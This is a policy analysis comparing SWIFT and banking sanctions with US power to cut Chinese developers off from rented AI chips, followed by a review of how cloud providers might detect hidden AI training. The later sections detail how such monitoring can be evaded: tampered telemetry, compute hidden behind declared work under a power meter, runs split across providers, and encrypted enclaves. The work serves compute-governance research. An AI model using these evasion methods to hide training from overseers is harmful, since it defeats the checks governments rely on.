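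A threat like this turns foreign banks into enforcers. The US Treasury does not have to find every forbidden payment if banks in Paris and Frankfurt refuse them in advance. Banks also refuse some legal payments, because a doubtful client may bring in less than it costs to check. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 22 per cent between 2011 and 2019, which left some countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania with few banking links to the rest of the world. Cipriani and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the cost of checks against money laundering and terrorist finance. Fear of sanctions also contributed, but it was only part of the cause.

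The case also shows how long evasion can last inside a system the United States supposedly watches. Staff at BNP Paribas left clients' names out of payment messages and sent Sudanese payments through other banks to disguise their origin. The American banks that cleared the dollars saw only what the messages contained. BNP Paribas had already moved the money when prosecutors caught it and it changed its behaviour.

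### Iran loses SWIFT again

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect Iranian banks or face sanctions. The EU had stayed in the agreement, so European law no longer required SWIFT to disconnect them. SWIFT still suspended certain Iranian banks that November. It calls this an isolated event and says it acted in "the interest of the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system".

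The episode shows that Washington could close a European hub without European consent. Cipriani and colleagues note that American sanctions on SWIFT would have seriously damaged the world economy, and SWIFT's managers had good reason to avoid them. The EU's own channel for trade with Iran was no substitute. It completed its first transaction, for medical equipment, only in March 2020.

Again, nobody can isolate the effect of losing SWIFT, because American sanctions on Iranian oil returned the same month. Eight buyers, including China and India, received temporary exemptions. Food and medicine were exempt throughout, but exemptions help only if a bank is willing to handle the payment. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank that studies the Middle East, Iran's workarounds were expensive and cumbersome, and Iran struggled to pay even for Russian wheat.

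This time Iran made no concession, and from July 2019 it exceeded the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment. The lack of European support may partly explain this, but Washington was also demanding more. It now wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, limit its missiles and withdraw its forces from Syria. It had also just abandoned the deal Iran had made to escape the previous round of sanctions. *Counting the cost of financial warfare* (Gjoza, 2019) argues that financial sanctions win few political victories because the demands attached to them are too great, and the contrast between 2012 and 2018 fits that view.

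### Russia from 2022

Western politicians considered removing Russia from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, said this would amount to "a declaration of war", and the politicians dropped the idea. American and German banks used SWIFT the most for business with Russian banks, so their countries stood to lose the most.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and its allies cut off only selected banks from SWIFT. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March and three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. It also disconnected four Belarusian banks. The EU left out Gazprombank, which handled payments for the Russian gas that Europe still bought. The EU added other Russian banks in March and July 2025, and in July it extended the ban from SWIFT messaging to all transactions with the listed banks.

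Because the EU applied different measures to different banks, researchers could separate the effects of each measure much better than they could for Iran. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, used daily records from the system that settled large euro payments. They compared sanctioned with unsanctioned Russian banks and estimated the effect of losing SWIFT separately from the effects of asset freezes and limits on borrowing.

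Exclusion from SWIFT in 2022 cut a bank's euro payments by about 99.9 per cent, whereas the borrowing limits that the EU imposed in 2014 cut payments by a little over half. The 2022 estimates come from only ten excluded banks, some of which were also under other sanctions, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt. Payments had already fallen by about 99 per cent before the ban took effect, because other banks stopped dealing with the named ones as soon as it was announced.

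The effect on trade was much smaller. Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* examined Russian customs records up to 2023, using older records that named the bank behind each transaction. It compared firms that had used an excluded bank with firms that traded the same kind of product with the same country through another bank. Products under export controls appear in both groups, so the comparison removes most of the effect of trade sanctions.

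| Measure | Imports from Western countries | Exports to Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT exclusions, March 2022 | down 24.2% | down 18.9% |
| Second SWIFT exclusions, June 2022 | down 36.7% | down 17.3% |
| Departure of Western banks | down 48.8% | down 22.5% |

These percentages are differences between groups of firms, not Russia's total losses. If a firm at an excluded bank lost an order to a Russian competitor at a bank that was not excluded, the comparison counts a loss even though Russia had none. The comparison also has to rely on which bank each firm used in 2017, and some firms had surely switched by 2022, which would make the result less accurate.

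The largest effect came from banks leaving Russia without any government ordering them to. Goldman Sachs announced its exit on 10 March 2022, and JPMorgan, Deutsche Bank and Citibank soon followed. Citibank had handled more Russian import transactions in 2016 than any other bank. The banks left because they had weighed the risks or were worried about shareholders and customers.

Russia's trade with countries outside the Western alliance fell less. After the first exclusions, EU exports to Russia by the affected route fell by 24 per cent and American exports by 53 per cent, while Chinese exports fell by less than 5 per cent. Jiao and Wei found that firms got round the exclusions by using other currencies, especially the yuan, but found no significant increase in barter.

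A Russian bank excluded from SWIFT lost nearly all its euro payments. Its customers lost part of their Western trade, but their trade with China was barely affected. Customers could switch to other banks, and Russia could trade more with other countries. The exclusions did not end the war, which was still going on when the EU excluded more banks in 2025, but they may have made it more expensive for Russia.

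### Where the payments went

Excluded banks seldom lose all access to the world's payment system. Of the banks Matvos and Neiman studied that listed any correspondent, 87 per cent had one for dollars before the United States sanctioned them, and 28 per cent did afterwards. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, banks that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. European and British sanctions often named the same banks, so US sanctions were not the only cause of the decline.

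Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan also lost some of their access to dollars and euros, although they might have been expected to take over the excluded banks' business. Foreign banks apparently decided that each country as a whole was too risky. The unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan. In 2021, the dollar or euro gave Belarusian banks the shortest route to more than 80 per cent of financial institutions abroad, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025, the dollar and euro together gave the shortest route to less than half of them, and the yuan to about 20 per cent. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

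American officials probably know less about these payments as a result. Two American banks handle the fertiliser payment in its original form. If it travels through a chain of banks elsewhere, an American bank may see only the last intermediary, and if the companies settle in yuan, there may be no American bank involved. This is an inference, because Matvos and Neiman measured the routes payments took, not what American officials know about them. The inference is consistent with the Russian central bank's decision in April 2022 to stop publishing the names of institutions that use SPFS, its own messaging system.

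The loss of visibility is harder to trace in Iran's case, because Iran was already using front companies and other disguises before 2012. Each exclusion gave it more reason to use them. American investigators can still follow some of these payments, especially when a front company needs dollars, but they first have to find out who is behind the company.

The United States keeps some influence even over payments that involve no dollars. China and Russia now settle most of their trade in their own currencies, but Ma reports in the *South China Morning Post* that payments still get stuck because Chinese banks limit their exposure to American sanctions. Like BNP Paribas, a Chinese bank that does a little business with Russia and a lot in dollars has to choose between the two.

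### What carries over to rented compute

A payment message shows who paid whom and how much, which is much of what an investigator wants to know, but a cloud bill doesn't show what the work was for. Tracking payments was also most useful when investigators already had a suspect. By analogy, a government worried about a particular Chinese developer might learn a lot from its cloud bills, but the history of payment tracking gives little reason to expect that bills would reveal an unknown project among thousands of customers. The BNP Paribas case also showed that investigators can trust the names in such records only as far as they can trust the intermediary that supplies them.

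Exclusion worked almost completely against named banks but much less well against their countries. In computing, similarly, a Chinese developer could lose its account while another Chinese company, which the United States has not named, rents the same chips. To affect China's AI work, the United States would have to exclude companies by nationality or persuade providers to avoid Chinese customers in general. The financial record suggests that providers might avoid them without being told to if they feared a large enough penalty. A provider in Malaysia needs future deliveries of American chips somewhat as a French bank needs dollars. The threat of losing those deliveries is weaker, though, because the provider's existing chips would keep working, while an American bank can close a dollar account in a day.

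When exclusion helped change a government's policy, as it did in Iran between 2012 and 2015, the target could regain access by meeting the demand. After the events of 2018, a Chinese developer has some reason to doubt that it could do the same.

The United States needed no ally's permission to fine BNP Paribas, and it could force SWIFT to comply in 2018, though this caused a dispute with Europe. But allied consent also affects how much damage a sanction does. When Western countries restricted investment in South Africa in the 1980s, Britain and Germany, the two largest investors, did not adopt binding limits. Cipriani and colleagues cite an estimate that the sanctions cost South Africa less than 0.25 per cent of national output a year.

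Once SWIFT's records left American soil, the United States needed consent to monitor them. The EU gave it in exchange for limits on searches and a share of the results, and almost half of the leads from all searches now go to Europol. A third country that hosts a data centre has a similar bargaining position. The machines and their records are on its territory, so it can ask for something in return for letting Washington see them.

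## Whether access to computing power can be cut off, and what the threat is worth

The United States has power over rented compute through the design and manufacture of chips, the ownership of data centres, and the sale of cloud services. One company can do all three, as Amazon does. But if a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in its own data centre and rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the United States has power over it mainly because the chips came from an American company.

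### Who controls each layer

The shares for cloud services below come from *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025). These shares cover all kinds of cloud computing, while King's estimate for data centres covers only advanced AI computing power.

| Layer | Who leads | What US law can do | How soon a renter feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | American companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them | Require a licence for exports, resale and some later changes of use | Months or years, since existing chips keep working |
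| Ownership of data centres | American cloud providers held about 80 per cent of advanced AI computing power at the end of 2025 | Restrict what American owners do, and press foreign owners through their need for chips | Hours, if the owner obeys |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the on-demand market, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent much of the rest | Make American companies hand over records and refuse sanctioned customers, even abroad | Hours |

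US export law still applies to a chip after it is sold. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, including processors made in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, explains that the rule keeps this worldwide reach and closes some loopholes. A foreign product is normally exempt from US export law if American parts make up a small enough share of it. That exemption no longer applies when the seller knows that the chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that takes on such a customer years after buying its chips also needs a licence, even if it bought them second-hand.

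The law firm calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable, so a provider might fight an order to end one.

Export law is weakest inside the United States. Tan points out that selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few tools to stop the company from renting the chip to a Chinese customer. A Chinese developer that lost its chips in Malaysia because of the November rule could therefore try to rent some in Virginia. The US Treasury could still put a named developer on its sanctions list, which would bar American companies from dealing with it.

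The United States can therefore control nearly all of the market, but only part of it quickly. Abroad, the November rule relies on the slower form of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that overseas data centres will "face future export restrictions" if they continue existing Chinese rentals without a licence.

### Host countries have a say

Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied why some countries host mostly American cloud data centres and others mostly Chinese ones. They counted the availability zones (groups of roughly one to three large data centres) that the three biggest American and three biggest Chinese cloud companies operated in October 2023. Of the 526 zones, 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories. American companies owned 219 of those 316.

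The study tests three explanations. Cloud companies may follow trade, building where their customers are. Each great power may push its own data centres into other countries and keep its rival's out. Or host governments may choose for themselves, through investment rules, subsidies and public contracts.

American allies would host American data centres whether the United States pressured them or they chose freely, so alliances cannot show which explanation is right. Military disputes can, because a host government that was free to choose would keep out a hostile country's data centres, whereas a great power might push its data centres into a country it also threatens. China did sponsor an Alibaba data centre in Manila while its ships clashed with Philippine ones.

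Host governments seem to have kept some foreign providers out. By the study's estimates, if a zone has a 60 per cent chance of being American in a country that has had no military dispute with the United States since 1990, the chance falls to about 40 per cent in a country that has had one, with trade and alliances unchanged. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States, yet hosted only American zones. Differences in trade on their own accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation between countries, security ties on their own for 36 per cent, and the two together for 49 per cent.

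The sample is small, and the separate effects lose statistical significance once the model accounts for country-specific differences. A company may also choose on its own to avoid a hostile country. The distribution of zones has also changed since 2023, when all those in Malaysia and Thailand were Chinese. Tan reports that by May 2026, big American cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in those two countries and Indonesia.

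Hosts have this freedom because there are two suppliers. When there was only one, a government that refused its data centres had to go without, which few could manage. There are now two suppliers of general cloud computing, but barely a second for advanced AI computing. Tan writes that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of domestic AI chips to export, so a Malaysian company that falls out with the US government cannot yet replace its Nvidia chips with a similar number of Huawei's.

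For now, host governments can make a cutoff more damaging for Washington but would struggle to prevent one. They have reason to object, because they would lose revenue and a foreign government would be deciding who may use machines on their soil. To deter them from helping renters, the November rule lists import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats may work while Chinese chips are scarce, but they also give hosts a reason to welcome a second supplier as soon as one can deliver.

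### Why a renter can leave more easily than a bank

A developer can move a training run elsewhere without anyone else having to move, whereas a bank would need its counterparties to move with it. The run needs enough comparable chips with fast links between them, but those chips can be anywhere. For example, Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to Blackwell chips.

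Losing access to SWIFT hurt the Russian banks concerned far more than it hurt Russia, but a company cut off from rented compute may itself escape most of the harm. A developer that loses 10,000 rented chips has to look for another 10,000, which takes some time and may mean paying a higher rent.

But if every Chinese developer lost access at once, together they would have to replace the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, by King's lowest estimate. Few would find what they needed, because Chinese companies already use some of the computing power that American companies don't own, and most of the rest presumably has customers. So although cutting off one company would probably have little effect, cutting off the whole country could have a severe one, at least until China had more chips of its own.

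Renters that use the chips to answer customers' requests resemble banks, because an interruption quickly disrupts their service. In December 2021, a brief accidental outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners in the eastern United States. A Chinese company serving foreign users from rented chips would have similar trouble within minutes of a cutoff. A cutoff would put less pressure on a company training a model, which could pause the run for a month and then resume it.

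Thechip supply is more like a hub such as SWIFT than rented compute is, because almost any provider that could replace an American one also depends on American-designed chips. However, the US government cannot switch off chips it has already allowed to be sold abroad.

### A cutoff on day 60

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 chips for a 90-day training run, at $3 per chip-hour. The run would take 21.6 million chip-hours and cost about $65 million. On day 60, when the developer has spent about $43 million, the US government orders the provider to cut off access, and the provider obeys within the hour.

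The developer loses little of its work. Chips often fail in runs of this size, so developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. A checkpoint holds the weights and the other numbers that the training program needs to continue. For a model with a trillion weights, it might take up 14 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in a little over three hours. If the developer copies a checkpoint home every day, it loses about a day of computing, worth $720,000.

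It then has 31 days of work left, and the delay depends on what chips it can find:

| Situation after the order | Run ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds 10,000 equivalent chips after three weeks | Day 112 | 22 days |
| It moves at once to its own chips, which do a third as much work per day | Day 153 | 63 days |
| It kept checkpoints only with the provider, and starts again on equivalent chips after three weeks | Day 171 | 81 days |
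| It finds no other chips | Never | It keeps the day-60 model |
| It had bought the original chips | Day 90 | None |

Even the day-60 model is worth having. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, and a model often improves a good deal in that phase, so an unfinished model is worse than one trained on a 60-day plan. A short finishing phase on whatever chips the developer has left can recover much of the difference. Under the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, having a third less computing power would raise the model's error in predicting text by only about 2 per cent, though that could still matter if the developer was trying to match the best models in the world.

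A developer that loses access to rented chips mainly loses their future use. RAND estimates that owners replace chips after three to four years, and in four years 10,000 chips could complete about 16 training runs of 90 days each. If Washington ordered a cutoff on day 60, a developer that had bought the chips could still complete all 16 runs, while a renter would be two-thirds of the way through its first and would have to find chips elsewhere for the rest. Renting therefore gives the supplier a real advantage, but it depends on the renter failing to find other chips for years. It does much less to stop a particular model that worries the supplier, because an order on day 91 would leave the finished model intact.

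The example also assumes that access is cut off without warning, but American rules often give notice. The November rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and gives data centres with existing Chinese rentals 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. A developer that began a 90-day run on the day the rule took effect could finish it by the deadline.

### When cloud companies withdrew service

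The best-known withdrawals of cloud service have involved email, office software and storage. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court for access to its data and to software it had paid for, and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July.

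The Nayara case shows that a provider can cut off a customer quickly, and may do so without an order from its own government or the customer's. It also shows why a cutoff may not last. Nayara could go to court in its own country, where Microsoft has a large business to protect, and within days it had a substitute for the simplest of the services. The case is not evidence of whether the threat of a cutoff changes behaviour, because Microsoft was trying to comply with sanctions and wanted no concession from Nayara.

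In another case that year, the customer apparently moved its data before the provider acted. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's services. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had apparently moved the data out of the country within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The data took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, more than 500 times the size of the checkpoint in the example above, so a developer with even a few hours' warning could save its model.

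Customers may also leave over a cutoff that the provider denies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. That October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

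### Renewals and long contracts

Contracts of five to seven years would rarely come up for renewal, so they would offer few of the chances to negotiate that RAND counts on. The renewals would also be negotiated between two companies. A provider that wants to keep its chips in use will discuss price and delivery, but it has no reason to ask for a change in Chinese policy. The US government has no part in the talks unless the law requires its approval.

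The November rule requires a licence in many cases. Because BIS will consider applications one by one, it could ask for something in return for approving a rental. The government's leverage then comes from the licence, and the length of the contract matters mainly because it determines how much would be lost if BIS refused.

Cutting off a customer could cost the provider a lot of money. A five-year contract for 10,000 chips at $3 an hour per chip is worth about $1.3 billion. If the government ended it after one year, the provider would lose just over $1 billion in future rent, minus whatever it earned from new customers. If it could rent out all the chips at the same price after 60 days, it would lose only about $43 million. In a glut, it might lose most of the billion and would lobby hard against the order. The threat is therefore most credible when chips are scarce, which is also when the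 renter would find it hardest to replace them.

But scarcity can end before a contract expires. Tan expects the market for data centres in South-East Asia to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of the new capacity will serve Chinese customers. The more capacity American companies have built for those customers, the more a cutoff would cost the United States.

### Can Washington use the threat only once?

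Tan warns that Washington "can pull this lever only once" and worries that cutting off access too early would give up future leverage for a small gain and encourage Beijing to speed up its own chip production.

A government can cut off access, restore it and cut it off again, as happened with Iranian banks' access to SWIFT. Only the first cutoff would surprise renters, who would then spread their work over several providers and keep some chips in reserve. A second would still hurt those who had found nothing as good in the meantime. A government can also cut off only a few companies, though a limited cutoff is easier to escape. Tan's argument holds best for the most damaging cutoff, a sudden one covering all Chinese companies, after which few of them would ever again rely on American chips for important work.

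The threat to cut off access may also be losing value while it goes unused. Just Security's article predicts progress that would free China from having to buy American chips, and the same progress would reduce its need to rent them.

Tan also argues for acting sooner, on the grounds that Washington gains little by offering to sell Chinese companies slightly worse chips while they can rent the best ones. Beijing's response to the offer of H200s was lukewarm, and by June 2026 Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy the American chips that US regulators had approved for sale, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

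That refusal has two possible explanations. Beijing may have felt able to turn down H200s because its companies were renting Blackwells abroad, in which case cutting off rentals would make both kinds of access worth more in negotiations. Or it may care more about building its own industry than about having more computing power this year, in which case it would probably accept the loss of rentals too and offer nothing to get them back. Chinese companies' continued renting fits the first explanation somewhat better, since a government determined to do without American chips could have told them to stop. But rented chips do not compete with Huawei's for space in Chinese data centres, so Beijing might tolerate them for now and still refuse to make concessions for them.

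### Rare earths and the price of a cutoff

China has already shown that it can retaliate when the United States widens its export controls. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any company at least half owned by listed ones, including many Chinese subsidiaries. The next month China greatly widened the rare-earth controls it had introduced in April and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Tan describes the rare-earth restrictions as retaliation for the Affiliates Rule, though American tariffs also played a part.

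Xi Jinping and Donald Trump then met in South Korea, and in November 2025 both governments suspended their measures for a year. The suspension covered a major US export control introduced only weeks earlier.

A developer weighing the risk of a cutoff would take some comfort from China's ability to retaliate. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, and Beijing could answer a cutoff with another ban on rare earths. A factory without magnets stops when its stock runs out, while the developer in the example above might lose three weeks. The United States could therefore be less able than China to endure the dispute.

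The events of November 2026 give the developer more reason to worry. Early that month the United States and China extended their truce. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule and China paused its newer rare-earth controls, both until 10 January 2027. The United States issued the rule on remote access anyway on 16 November, as Trump set out to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury, which runs American financial sanctions, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

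Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the US restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, however, China extended its suspension of separate controls on exports of other critical minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) describes the extension as temporary relief in a fragile truce.

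Beijing may have decided that it could tolerate the rule, or it may be waiting to see how BIS applies it. Both Chinese suspensions expire before 17 February, the deadline for licensing existing rentals, so China can make its decision on minerals depend on how many of those licences BIS grants. Because BIS judges each application separately, it can also adjust its decisions in response to what China does.

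## What a cloud provider and its government can see

A provider can learn about a renter from the contract, the bill, the electricity the chips use, the traffic in and out of the building and, if it inspects them, the renter's files. It needs the first two to run its business. Each later source reveals more but is more intrusive, and providers normally stop well before inspecting files. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means. To get information from a provider, a government usually needs a legal demand or, if the provider is foreign, another party's help.

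### Names and bills

Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies. They found that providers already collect a new customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the internet address, time, device and language setting of each login, but that customers can fake much of this. They suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on the owners of a risky client. A cloud provider could afford such checks because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

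The bill is much more reliable, because the provider assigns the chips and counts the hours itself. If the 10,000 chips rented for 90 days in the earlier example are H100s, each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they could carry out at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40 per cent of capacity. Both figures assume 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large language models with those, so the true ceiling could be twice as high.

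The customer may have divided that total among several models, or used it to answer users' questions. The hardware requested helps distinguish these uses, since a customer who wants thousands of chips joined by very fast links is probably planning a large training run. The number of chips in use at once is another clue. A customer could keep each bill below a reporting threshold by training half a model with one provider and half with another, but each provider would still notice a very large cluster.

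A cloud provider cannot see how much its customers rent from other providers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Each provider would then learn when a customer close to the threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere.

### What the electricity gives away

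Training and inference use electricity differently. Each training cycle starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data. A backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation. Finally, the chips combine their results and update the weights, and the cycle repeats. Inference needs only forward passes. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether an observer could use such differences to identify training without seeing the customer's code.

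The largest of these studies, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), used sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. The researchers recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to the Blackwell B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work, such as graphics, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time with 30 seconds of readings, and almost as often with five seconds.

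The classifier also worked on chip models it had not seen before, as long as it had learned from a good variety of others. A version that had learned only from a consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises when the classifier had not learned from examples of that kind. The largest experiments used eight chips in one machine, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading training run, though Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to detect than training on one.

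The method depends on nobody having tampered with the readings. This is a reasonable assumption if the provider takes the readings and the renter controls only its own programs. It is less safe if the renter has whole machines to itself and installs its own operating system, or if a government relies on readings from a provider it does not trust.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The weight update was the best clue, because the chip draws noticeably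 less power while it waits for its memory during that phase.

Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update. An observer who recorded only five seconds of a longer cycle might miss the update. They also tested only one chip, and they note that an inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. An American company could arrange this in its own building, but the US government would need permission to do it in Indonesia.

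A meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the power draw. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, and the power falls by roughly 30 per cent at each pause. The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. When the frequency drifted moderately, such a test detected only 23 per cent of training runs. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

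The meter must take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so an ordinary electricity meter would be useless. All the data came from a computer simulation, because power measurements from large data centres are proprietary. The inference half is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues had to build it themselves and had no real measurements to check it against.

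Kimpson and colleagues list other sources that can produce the same rhythm, including servers that process long prompts in bulk, large batches of inference and the chips' own power controllers. Some data centres may also install batteries or similar equipment to smooth their power use for the grid, which would hide the rhythm from a meter outside the building. In a cloud data centre, many customers train models openly, and a meter on the whole building cannot show which customer is responsible for which signal.

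### Counting operations with a power meter

If every operation used the same amount of energy, a meter could also show how much computing a data centre had done. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and the voltage, all of which the operator can change. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared work an operator could hide behind declared work as a result. Leaving aside a smaller term for fans and other overheads, their limit is:

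hidden work = share of capacity declared × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares work that fills half the machine's capacity. Each declared operation could legitimately use anything from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.5. The operator runs the declared work at 1.0, lets the inspector assume 1.4 and uses the difference for hidden work. That work can take up 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 40 per cent of the machine's capacity, if the machine has enough spare time to run it.

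With measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the meter could in the worst case fail to detect hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 100 per cent because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit that real schedules may never reach, but one schedule that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid at least 41 per cent. They could reduce the limit to about 6 per cent only by giving the inspector much more than a meter, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions.

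A provider that trusts its own bills can ignore these problems, because the chip-hours billed set an upper limit on the compute a renter could have used. A government that has no access to those bills may hope to rely on a meter instead. On this evidence, the meter may show that a large training run is under way, but it is a poor guide to the run's size.

### When 98 per cent is not enough

A classifier that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers who say they are only running inference, and 20 of them are secretly training models. The classifier would flag nearly all of the 20, but also about 60 of the 1,980 honest customers, so about three out of four flagged customers would be innocent.

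Longer observation would help only somewhat, because a program that resembles training in one half-minute will probably resemble it in the next. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for a provider that had to report customers to a regulator. They suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier only to check those declarations and flag doubtful cases, and following up those cases in person.

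Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinct signatures classifiers rely on may converge. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model improves by attempting problems and having its answers scored, so the chips spend much of their time producing answers, as they do in inference. The experiments above mostly tested more conventional training.

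### Traffic in and out

Providers measure the data that enters and leaves their buildings, and some charge for it. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run sends a great deal of data between chips in regular patterns and very little to the outside world. A model that serves the public receives a stream of small requests from many addresses and sends back small answers. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic but not its size, its timing or the address at the other end. A customer can hide that address by routing the traffic through an intermediary.

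Large transfers can reveal the size of a model and the progress of its training. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 terabytes, while the finished weights might need only two. A provider that sees 14 terabytes leave for the same address every night can guess that the customer is saving its work, and can roughly estimate the model's size. If that customer then sends a single two-terabyte file and stops renting its chips, the run has probably finished, but by then the customer has already moved the model elsewhere.

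Traffic might also reveal a training run that a customer has split between several providers, because the parts have to exchange updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes such detection as possible but difficult unless the providers share information, and notes that newer training methods need less communication between the parts.

### Code, data and the finished model

A provider that could read the customer's files would learn far more. The code shows what kind of model the customer is building, and the training data often shows why, since radar images suggest a different purpose from legal contracts. With the finished weights, the provider could run the model and test what it can do. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider currently cannot check such details without looking directly at the customer's code or data, which providers deliberately arrange not to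 do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a less intrusive method, checking whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing. Weights change constantly during training but not during inference. In 2025, the paper estimated that such a check might take up to three years to develop. The check would identify training, but not what the training was for.

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit over the internet. But the chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and whoever controls the machine could in principle copy them at that point. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor reserve an area of memory for the renter's program and keep the provider's software out of it. Anything that leaves this area is encrypted with keys the provider does not have.

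The renter needs assurance that the protection is real, since the provider owns the machine. The chip uses a secret key built in at the factory to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. The renter checks the signature and only then sends the key that unlocks its data. Nvidia has offered this protection on its AI chips since the H100. Switching it on also disables the chip's detailed performance counters, because they could reveal what the program was doing.

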